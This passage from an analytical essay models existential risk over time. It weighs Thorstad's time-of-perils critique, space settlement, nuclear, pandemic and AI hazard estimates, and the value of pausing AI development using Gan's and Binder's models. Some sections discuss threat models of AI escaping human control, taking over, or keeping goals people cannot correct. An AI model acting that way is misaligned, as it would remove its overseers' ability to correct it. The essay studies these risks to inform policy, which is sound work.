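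The planner's rule in the wealth models gives some support to the argument about unity, because it makes the hazard rate inversely proportional to what the planner has at stake. Multiplying the stake by twenty would therefore cut a 20% risk to about 1%, but the table shows that the risk would have to fall much further. This calculation treats unity only as a stronger motive to pay for safety. A united world would also have no need for nuclear arsenals, and the factor of twenty does not limit that benefit. It is harder to show that such a world is likely within a few centuries.

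### Would settling other planets help?

Sagan thought that every civilisation that wanted to survive would have to settle other planets, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the same view. They reason that a catastrophe on one planet would spare the others. Suppose each of five planets has an independent 10% risk of catastrophe per century, and survivors always resettle the lost planets. The chance of losing all five in the same century is 0.001%. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of a catastrophe that spreads to all five, the chance of losing them all is slightly above 1%, and adding more planets would hardly change it.

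*High risk, low reward* argues that the dangers people worry about most could spread between planets. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but natural disasters contribute only about one in ten thousand to Ord's total risk of one in six. Climate change, which other planets would also escape, adds one in a thousand. Terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars, and a small colony there would hardly stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

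Settlements around other stars would be safer, because nothing travels faster than light and people might have years to prepare for a danger spreading from elsewhere. But settling many stars would take millennia. If it took two thousand years, humanity would have a 1% chance of surviving until then at a risk of 20% a century, but a 67% chance at 2%. The argument is therefore least helpful to people who think the current risk is high. Some scholars also think that settling space would create new dangers, such as wars between settlements.

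### Could AI make safety permanent?

Advanced AI might end the dangerous period much sooner. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that a single entity could gain control of civilisation and use that control to manage every existential risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. This leaves a large gap in his case, since AI is the one proposed solution that might arrive soon and deal with many dangers at once.

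*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad's work, suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might neutralise the other existential risks. According to the critique, this outcome may be unlikely, but not wildly so.

The AI would have to be extremely reliable. If it had a 1% chance per century of failing disastrously, the risk could never fall below about 1% per century, however well it handled everything else. The same applies to human institutions, and Thorstad asks whether anyone can expect an institution founded today to survive for millions of years. An AI might do better, because engineers can copy software exactly and check the copies for errors.

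But keeping an AI's goals the same for a very long time could itself be dangerous, as in Growiec and Prettner's scenario of an AI that people can't correct when growth turns harmful. In their numerical analysis, the extinction hazard rises either with the logarithm of consumption or towards an upper limit, so the dangerous period never ends.

The logarithmic version allows a long period of apparent safety. Suppose the annual hazard is 0.01% multiplied by the logarithm of consumption, which starts at zero and rises by 0.2 a year. After a century, the hazard is 0.2% a year and $H$ is 0.1, so civilisation has had a 90% chance of surviving. After a thousand years, $H$ is 10 and the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000. A civilisation that lived through its first century with such an AI could easily think the danger was over. To provide lasting safety, AI must keep to good goals for a very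 long time while still letting people correct bad ones.

### How likely does the hypothesis have to be?

Thorstad's 2022 paper calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* makes the weaker claim that the hypothesis is not well supported. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but neither claim justifies ignoring the hypothesis, because even a small probability of a very long future can account for most of the expected value.

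Suppose someone gives a 5% probability to a dangerous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, and a 95% probability to a risk of 20% a century forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.05 × 160 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 8.1 centuries. Nearly 99% of that value comes from the scenario in which the risk falls. If that scenario had a probability of only 0.5%, it would still contribute about 89% of the value.

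*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5 or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement but that 0.5% seemed too low. The critique also quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Neither judgement rests on a calculation. Still, Thorstad's objections seem far too weak to make the probability negligible.

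He can reply that the relevant probability is that of a short dangerous period followed by extremely low risk, so a general hope that the world will become safer isn't enough. If each tenfold reduction in the later risk is also ten times less likely than the one before, each possibility contributes about the same expected value, and no single remote possibility dominates. Some philosophers also object on principle to letting tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what people should do.

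The critique's second objection, which doesn't depend on the world ever becoming safer, is that a constant risk is the wrong way to represent uncertainty. Stern's figure of 0.1% a year implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years. According to the critique, the annual figure is much more believable than this consequence. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is 18%. Using the average of the two rates gives only 0.4%, because it ignores that a civilisation that has lasted that long almost certainly faced the lower rate.

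Some suspected dangers may not exist at all. If superintelligence is impossible, for example, it is impossible in every century, so the risks in different centuries are not independent. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, a 20% chance per century of killing everyone. The risk this century is then 10%. Treating each of twenty centuries as a separate 10% risk would give a 12% chance of survival, but the true chance is 51%, because humanity is certain to survive this danger if it isn't real.

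Transition risks create a similar problem for Thorstad's constant $r$. Suppose a single dangerous invention has a 10% chance of arriving in any century if it hasn't arrived already. When it arrives, it has a 50% chance of destroying civilisation, and otherwise the world is safe forever. The risk this century is 5%. Half of all civilisations in this position would survive permanently, whereas a constant 5% risk per century would eventually destroy them all.

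### If the danger never ends

The dangerous period may also never end. In that case, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that acceleration can shorten civilisation's expected life.

Their example is the wealth model with $\gamma$ below 1, where richer people still want extra consumption too much to keep paying for more safety. The hazard eventually settles at

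$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\beta+\gamma-1}\left[\rho - \frac{(\beta-\alpha)(1-\gamma)}{\beta}\,g\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate and $g$ the growth rate of technology. With a $\gamma$ of 0.5 and the other parameters from their main simulation, this comes to 0.5% a year. A civilisation at that level lasts 200 years on average, whereas one that stopped at today's assumed hazard of 0.1% would last a thousand. Getting to the richer world quickly could therefore cost centuries of expected life.

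A simple rule covers such cases when the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Let $h$ be the present hazard per year and $L$ the number of years civilisation can expect to last. If a sudden leap takes the world one year ahead, it avoids a year's risk of losing everything that follows, which is worth about $hL$ years. It also loses the year it skipped. The change in expected life is therefore

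$$hL - 1.$$

A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives civilisation an expected life of 1,000 years. If the present hazard is 0.1% and the expected life is also 1,000 years, skipping a year through faster progress leaves the expected life unchanged. Each year skipped shortens it by half a year if a more dangerous future reduces it to 500 years, but lengthens it by nine years if it is 10,000 years. Faster progress therefore makes civilisation last longer only if later conditions are, on the whole, safer than present ones.

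### Does progress bring the end closer?

A future's value depends on its quality as well as its length. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord combines the two by plotting how good life is at each date and measuring the area under the curve. He applies this method to faster progress in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024).

Ord shows that whether speeding up progress has a lasting benefit depends on how humanity ends. He imagines a burst of progress that puts every part of civilisation, including its science, economy and moral norms, one year ahead of where it would have been. Economists usually see this as a lasting benefit because, if life keeps getting better, reaching each stage a year earlier makes people better off at every later date. But this argument assumes that humanity never ends.

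Suppose humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out. The burst of progress then replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality. If $q(t)$ is the quality of life at time $t$ and humanity ends at $T$, the gain is about $q(T) - q(0)$. If life is four times as good by the end as it is today, humanity gains the equivalent of three years at today's quality.

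Now suppose that progress leads to an invention that soon kills everyone. The burst brings this invention forward by a year too. People live through the same history as before, except for the first year, so humanity loses $q(0)$, the value of one present year. Life is better at most dates before the end, but its total value is always lower.

Ord compares the usual economic argument for progress to a Ponzi scheme. People each year receive benefits that would have gone to people the next year, and nobody in the model loses out because it has no last year. Economists can also avoid the problem by discounting the future, but then they recommend progress only because society cares less about the people who will lose out.

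Ord's list of endings that progress brings forward includes catastrophes such as nuclear war, resource exhaustion, and the gradual build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. Nuclear war only partly belongs on this list, because much of its danger is a state risk. Advancing all progress by a year wouldn't necessarily bring a war forward by a year, and it might reduce the danger by bringing better safeguards sooner. Ord himself recommends models in which the end depends partly on progress and partly on the date.

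The rule for expected life extends to such cases. If $V$ is the expected value of the future, measured in years at today's quality of life, skipping a year changes the total by about $hV - 1$. In Ord's example of the fatal invention, nothing threatens humanity until the invention arrives, so $h$ is zero and people lose a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider futures so long that even a small reduction in risk outweighs the lost year, so their conclusion is compatible with Ord's.

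Progress might also protect humanity from natural disasters, but Ord observes that natural risk is small. Achieving complete protection a year earlier would avoid a risk of at most 1 in 870,000. That alone would make up for the lost year only if the future were worth more than 870,000 years at today's quality of life.

Ord allows that progress may be much better than stagnation, and he doesn't conclude that it is bad. But he argues that if advancing everything together is harmful and advancing some parts is beneficial, advancing the remaining parts must be more harmful than advancing everything. The best policy might then be to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying some science and technology.

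The calculation still has to allow for the danger of hurrying. If $h$ now includes only state hazard, and compressing a year's progress adds $d$ to the transition hazard, skipping the year changes the value of the future by about

$$(h-d)V - 1.$$

Even a 5% chance of a future worth a million years makes $V$ at least 50,000, so the lost year hardly matters. If $V$ is 50,000 and the state hazard is 0.1% a year, skipping the year gains about 49 years, provided hurrying adds no danger. If hurrying adds 0.2 percentage points to the transition hazard, skipping the year loses about 51 years.

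## Which real dangers grow with years, and which with inventions?

The calculations so far have assumed hazard rates, usually 0.1% or 0.01% a year. The fossil record gives a fairly firm upper limit on the real rate for natural risks, but estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI rest mostly on people's judgement.

### Natural disasters

The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes builds up with time. These events have never wiped out humanity, so we can't calculate the rate of extinction by counting past cases. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead puts a limit on that rate based on how long humans have already survived.

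If natural causes have a constant hazard of $\mu$ a year, the chance of lasting $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. A rate that would have given early humans almost no chance of reaching the present is hard to believe. Ruling out every rate that gives them less than one chance in ten means that

$$\mu < \frac{\ln 10}{t}.$$

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a much stricter test, which rules out an extinction rate only if it gives humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. This test sets a higher upper limit, but the true rate is almost certainly below it.

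| Record of survival | Yearly risk is below (one-in-ten test) | Yearly risk is below (one-in-a-million test) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, *Homo sapiens* with older fossils | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figure of 1 in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite therefore combines the longest record with the more lenient test. It is also based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, not of a single species. Most *Homo* species died out, so the figure may understate the danger to any one of them. But even the weakest bound, 1 in 14,000, is fourteen times lower than 0.1% a year.

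One objection is that anyone who studies the fossil record will find that their ancestors survived, however high the risk of extinction was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it changes the bounds by less than a factor of two if the ability to do science arises by a single chance step. If extinction were common, the few species that survived long enough to do science would mostly have developed it early, so they would see only a short record of survival. The argument fails if science can appear only after a nearly fixed and very long time, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

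Other evidence broadly agrees with these bounds. The highest extinction rate cited for mammals, about 1 in 560,000 a year, is slightly above the tightest bound but well below the others. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but humans survived the most severe one of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

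The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. Some natural dangers may have grown, because a disease can now cross the world by plane and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. But for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest bound.

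### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons began as an invention, but their danger has since depended more on politics than on research. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2026 it had about 12,187, with 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in IPS Noticias' *Potencias nucleares modernizan sus arsenales ante creciente tensión militar* (2026). Yet *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting report on nuclear risk, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35% and judged this similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

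The danger of nuclear war comes in bursts. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Russia's war on Ukraine in 2022 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in war. In 2022, American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

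These bursts complicate the argument that faster progress avoids years of nuclear risk. If crises happen at random, one less year with nuclear arsenals avoids an average year's worth of danger. But new technology causes some crises, as when one country deploys a missile that threatens its rival's arsenal, and developing that missile sooner only makes the crisis happen earlier.

The best estimates of nuclear risk come from surveys. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports how likely 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) thought it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread over about twenty years, that is roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

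History can't show which group is closer to the truth. Eighty-one years have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war, but by the one-in-ten test that rules out only hazards above 2.8% a year. Surveys also reflect changes in mood. In the UN Global Risk Report, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, large-scale war rose 16 places in two years, while pandemics and other biological threats dropped out of the top ten in every region. Politics changed a good deal in those two years, but it is hard to think of anything that reduced biological risk enough to explain the drop.

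A nuclear war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over the next century. The experts' rate implies a 23% chance of a war this deadly in that time, so Ord's figure would be right if about one in 230 of these wars destroyed civilisation. At the superforecasters' rate, the fraction would have to be about one in 50. Nobody has evidence that could determine the fraction.

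Some people would still call nuclear danger part of a transition. In one online debate, a commenter argued that nuclear weapons are now a permanent danger that rises and falls with geopolitics, and saw no reason to expect later inventions to be different. Another agreed about nuclear weapons but preferred to treat the whole journey to a much safer world as one transition. Similarly, a freak wave may wash a sailor overboard while he puts up a sail. He is exposed to waves whenever he is on deck, but the danger is also part of the risk of putting up the sail. The first commenter asked why the journey should end in near-perfect safety instead of a lasting risk of, say, 1%. The second replied that it might not, but that humanity could then not expect a very long future, so what matters is whether it has any chance of reaching a safer state.

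That is a reasonable way to think about humanity's long-term prospects, but it confuses questions about the pace of technological progress. Nuclear danger builds up with calendar time, even if it ends one day, so reaching a given level of technology twice as fast would halve the time spent exposed to it along the way.

### Engineered pandemics and the spread of known techniques

The risk of engineered pandemics depends on the spread of existing technology as well as on time and invention. Virologists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, but few people could have repeated their work. As equipment gets cheaper and expert advice becomes easier to get, more people can do this kind of work. The risk can then rise even if researchers discover nothing new.

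Suppose $N$ people are able to make a catastrophic pathogen, and each has a small chance $q$ of causing a catastrophe in any year. The hazard rate is $qN$. If $N$ starts at $N_0$ and grows at a rate $r$, cumulative risk after $T$ years is

$$H = \frac{qN_0}{r}\left(e^{rT}-1\right).$$

If the hazard starts at 0.01% a year and the number of capable people grows by 10% a year, the hazard reaches 1.5% a year after fifty years and $H$ is 0.15. If the number stayed constant, $H$ would be 0.005. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows why halting research may not hold the hazard steady. Governments would also have to slow the spread of techniques, for example by making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, or build up defences faster than the techniques spread.

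AI could speed up the spread of bioweapons skills by giving novices help they would otherwise need from an expert. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement to model attacks by individuals. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, a terrible disaster but far from extinction.

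In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts expected a similar jump in risk. The survey asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The specialists also expected safeguards to reduce the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

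A laboratory trial then gave more reassuring results. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

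These forecasters had started at 0.3% even though AI had already passed the virology test that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, but the mismatch is a good reason not to assume the fivefold increase has already happened. The trial is also limited, because newer models may help novices more. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

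An existential catastrophe would have to be much worse than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), a later version of the 2023 study on whether faster science is worth its dangers, includes estimates for such a catastrophe. The paper compares the normal course of science with a one-year pause. In the main model, pausing eventually leaves incomes about 0.25% lower and slows the fall in death rates. The pause also delays by a year the start of a dangerous period in which many more people can engineer deadly viruses.

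Clancy gauges the size of the danger using a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated each other's estimates. He infers that the dangerous period would begin around 2037 or 2038.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance that a given person dies | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added yearly chance of human extinction | 0.0002% | 0.023% |
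| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better, in years of the world's present wellbeing | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 472 |

If extinction is impossible, the benefits of science outweigh the danger as long as the added death rate stays below about 0.13% to 0.15% a year. That threshold is more than three times the experts' figure and over sixty times the superforecasters'. For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021.

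Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy the long-run future. On the experts' estimates, a pause is better if that future is worth more than a few centuries of the world's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' estimates, the future has to be worth tens of thousands of years of that wellbeing. Extinction also accounts for more than half of the deaths the experts expect.

The tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, and even after debate the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of about 140. Clancy also assumes that nobody can design a virus capable of killing everyone until the dangerous period begins. His model therefore can't show how much risk comes from techniques that already exist.

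He also considers the case where scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge and people need only better AI to misuse it. Pausing basic science would then give up the benefits without delaying the danger. Leaving extinction aside and using the experts' death rate, he estimates that a dollar spent on science would do 305 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns \$50,000 a year. If the danger were about to begin and a pause could still delay it, the figure would be 227. When danger comes from the spread of existing knowledge, policies need to slow that spread, and a pause in discovery may be a poor substitute.

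### Artificial intelligence

Even if every AI company stopped training stronger models, the existing ones could still help an attacker or give bad advice in a crisis. That danger might grow over the years, because people would find new uses for the models and connect them to more systems. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one that others have downloaded.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could make nuclear war more likely by speeding up escalation, amplifying human blind spots and flooding leaders with information during a crisis. This danger comes from using AI, but weapons invented in the 1940s would do the damage. Researchers could therefore count it in estimates of nuclear risk, AI risk or both.

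Expert rankings have the same problem. In October 2026, a Lancet commission of 37 specialists ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to health (Benton 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). Its category of malicious AI use includes bioweapons, so adding it to a separate estimate for engineered pandemics would count some of the same deaths twice. The commission compared threats by the years of healthy life people would lose to them up to 2100, which allows a ranking of harm to health but does not give a yearly chance of extinction.

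The danger that AI escapes human control and takes over depends much more on building stronger systems than on the passage of time. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI over the next century is 10%. Each figure combines the chance that people build such a system with the chance that it causes a catastrophe, and none separates the risk at the moment of building from the risk over the years of use.

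If today's AI systems are too weak to take over, a lasting halt in AI development would remove most of the risk of a takeover. How much it would remove depends on when the halt begins, because each new generation of models turns some of the risk of building new systems into a risk of running existing ones.

### What would remain if invention stopped?

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give a rough idea of how much risk depends on inventions that don't exist yet. In a quick calculation, riceissa excluded that risk and was left with between 0.3% and 4% a century. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the danger from engineered pandemics comes from existing techniques. The table repeats the calculation for each source of risk, with a low case that excludes everything that might need new inventions and a high case that excludes only unaligned AI and unforeseen dangers.

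| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the century | After a halt, low case | After a halt, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | 0 | 0 |
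| Other human-made dangers | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Sum | 19% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Average per year | 0.2% | 0.003% | 0.06% |

The remaining hazard is therefore between 0.003% and 0.06% a year. If a tenth of the pandemic risk comes from existing techniques and the rest of the low case stays the same, the hazard is about 0.006% a year.

The tournament forecasts don't narrow this range. The experts' extinction figure for engineered pathogens works out to about 2.3% a century, not far from Ord's 3.3%, but the superforecasters' is less than 0.02%. If the superforecasters are right, pandemics hardly affect the result, and the remaining risk comes mainly from nuclear war and environmental damage.

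In a 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. Both risks are too small in his list to change the test much. Doubling the nuclear figure and halving the climate figure would raise the low case from 0.31% to 0.36%.

The yearly averages also don't show how risk changes over time. Climate risk would keep rising after a halt if people kept burning fossil fuels, because warming depends on accumulated carbon dioxide. The danger from known biological techniques could rise too, as more people learned to use them. A halt today would also leave a more dangerous world than a halt in 2020, when Ord was writing, because today's AI models did not exist then.

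### Where the figure of 0.1% a year comes from

In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern discounted future people's wellbeing by 0.1% a year. He thought the only good reason to give it less weight was that those people might never exist. The rate was a modelling assumption that he didn't derive from evidence about any particular hazard. He remarked that the implied risk of almost 10% a century seemed high, since humanity could hardly have lasted as long as it has at that rate. The chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 1 in $10^{87}$.

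His remark shows only that the figure is far too high for natural risk. Human-made dangers are too recent for the same test. Civilisation would have had a 92% chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026 if the risk were 0.1% a year, and a 99% chance if it were 0.01%, so its survival is little evidence for one rate over the other.

Clancy takes Ord's total of one in six, subtracts one in ten for AI, and gets about 0.08% a year from everything else, which is close to Stern's figure. But most of that 0.08% comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, many of which may depend on future inventions. If Ord is right, much of the 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for the present comes from new technology, not from time passing. In that case, 0.01% a year is easier to defend as the risk from time alone, unless known biological techniques spread much faster than the defences against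 them.

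## What would slowing AI add to the total risk, and what would it remove?

Delaying AI gives every other danger more time to strike, but it also gives people more time to make AI safe. Let $b$ be the background hazard, meaning the yearly existential hazard from everything except the AI that people are delaying. A delay of $D$ years adds $bD$ to cumulative risk. Let $R$ be the cumulative risk that AI would bring without the delay. If the extra time removes a fraction $r$ of it, the delay lowers the total whenever

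$$rR > bD.$$

Suppose the risk from AI, $R$, is 0.10 and the background hazard, $b$, is 0.1% a year. A two-year delay adds 0.002 from background hazard, so it lowers the total risk if it makes AI more than 2% less dangerous. If the background hazard is 0.5% a year, the delay has to make AI more than 10% less dangerous.

| Background hazard per year | Cut in AI risk needed to justify 2 years | Cut needed to justify 10 years |
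|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 50% |

The AI Futures Project's target of 2040 would mean a ten-year delay if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

The more dangerous AI is, the smaller the percentage cut in $R$ needed to justify a delay. If AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, $R$ is 1.39, and a cut of 0.14% justifies a two-year delay at a background hazard of 0.1% a year. If AI has only a 1% chance, the cut has to be 20%. Two people who agree about background hazards and the pace of safety research can therefore still disagree about a delay if one of them thinks AI is already nearly safe.

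Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the same two dangers against each other. He was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### If AI changes the other risks

The rule charges a delay for $D$ years of background hazard. By any date after AI has arrived, that is the right charge only if AI would have ended all the other dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a superintelligence with good goals to reduce them a great deal, by helping governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, for example. If AI would have lowered the background hazard only to $b'$, the world would have faced that part of the danger anyway, and the delay has cost

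$$(b-b')D.$$

If AI halves a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a two-year delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, which a 1% cut in AI risk would offset. If AI leaves the background hazard unchanged, the delay adds no background risk by that date. If AI raises the hazard, perhaps by making bioweapons available to more people, the delay lowers the total risk even if AI becomes no safer.

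If AI starts a long decline in risk that ends in safety, the delay again adds the full $bD$ to the total risk over an unlimited future, because it postpones every stage of that decline.

The effect on total risk also depends on what governments restrict. If they restrict only the training of stronger models, people can still use existing ones to design vaccines or look for new pathogens. A restriction on all use of AI would take away that help during the delay.

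### What a month's pause is worth

The rule treats AI's danger as a single lump, but in practice it builds up as companies train and use stronger and stronger models. Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* follows this month by month. AI capability, $F$, rises from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Safety knowledge, $S$, grows with research. The hazard per month is

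$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S},$$

where $h$ is the state hazard of having a model at that level, $k$ is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and $\dot F$ is the speed of progress. Adding 0.69 to $S$ halves both kinds of hazard, and what researchers learn today also protects people from later, stronger models.

Suppose a company stops improving its models for a month, so that only state hazard remains. Call this hazard of standing still $w$. Meanwhile, researchers add $m$ to safety knowledge, which reduces every later hazard by about a fraction $m$. If $A$ is all the hazard still ahead, the month's research removes about $mA$. The net saving is therefore

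$$v = mA - w.$$

A pause is worthwhile as long as the knowledge gained each month, $m$, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the monthly hazard during the pause, $w$. If nobody learns anything, $m$ is zero and each month of the pause adds $w$ to the total risk.

This is the same break-even rule, except that the risk during the wait comes from AI systems already in use. Gan leaves out all other dangers. Including them would add a month's background hazard to $w$, the risk of waiting a month. At 0.1% a year, that adds only 0.00008.

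Longer pauses bring diminishing returns, because each month of research reduces the hazard that is left for the next month to remove. Over $\delta$ months, the total saving is

$$\frac{1-e^{-m\delta}}{m}\,v.$$

Both formulas assume that after the pause the company goes through the same stages at the same pace as it would have without one.

### The 18-month scenario

For his numerical example, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgments that a company developing AI at full speed would take 18 months to get from 0 to 1 on the capability scale, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI on the way. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of losing control would drop to about 40%.

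The 40% is an input to the model, not a prediction from it. Gan represents the capped regime as a year's pause at the very start, with the usual safety effort and no growth in computing power, and then calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to give a 40% risk. Each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which makes $m$ about 0.086. At the start, $A$ is 1.39 and $w$ is 0.0024, so a month's pause lowers $H$ by 0.117. The full year lowers it by 0.875, which leaves an $H$ of 0.511, or a 40% risk.

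Besides assuming an even split between state and step hazard, Gan places three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range. The company crosses that half in about three months because its models speed up its own research. His equations give approximately these values for a pause that starts at different points:

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Hazard of standing still, per month | Monthly cut in later hazard needed to break even | $H$ saved by a month's pause if research removes 8.3% |
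|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.4% | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 1.4% | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 4.8% | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 24% | −0.126 |

From month 15.9, a pause with the usual safety effort does more harm than good, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. That point comes at month 16.7 if the company moves its research computing into safety work during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it uses all its computing to serve customers.

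The break-even column is more reliable than the last one because it doesn't depend on the fitted 8.3%. At the start, a pause would still be worthwhile if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. The column also stays the same if AI is less dangerous overall, since the hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still shrink together. This matters because the 75% is well above most estimates. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. With a full-speed risk of 5%, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.004 of risk, which is still ten times what a month adds at a background hazard of 0.5% a year.

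The date of the turning point depends little on the assumption of an even split between state and step hazard. Under the same equations, the turning point comes just before month 15 if all the danger is state hazard, and just after month 17 if only a tenth is.

Two other assumptions matter more. Gan assumes the company keeps using its latest model throughout the pause. If it could lock that model away and return to an older one, the pause itself would be less dangerous and a later pause could still help. Gan also stops counting risk when capability reaches 1, assuming that AI still under human control can then help align its successors. If the danger continues beyond that point, late research protects people for much longer, and late pauses look better.

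### When stronger models teach researchers more

The best-known recent case for slowing down is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. This argument depends on how much safety researchers achieve in the extra time. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he is asking for limits on his own business as well as on its rivals.

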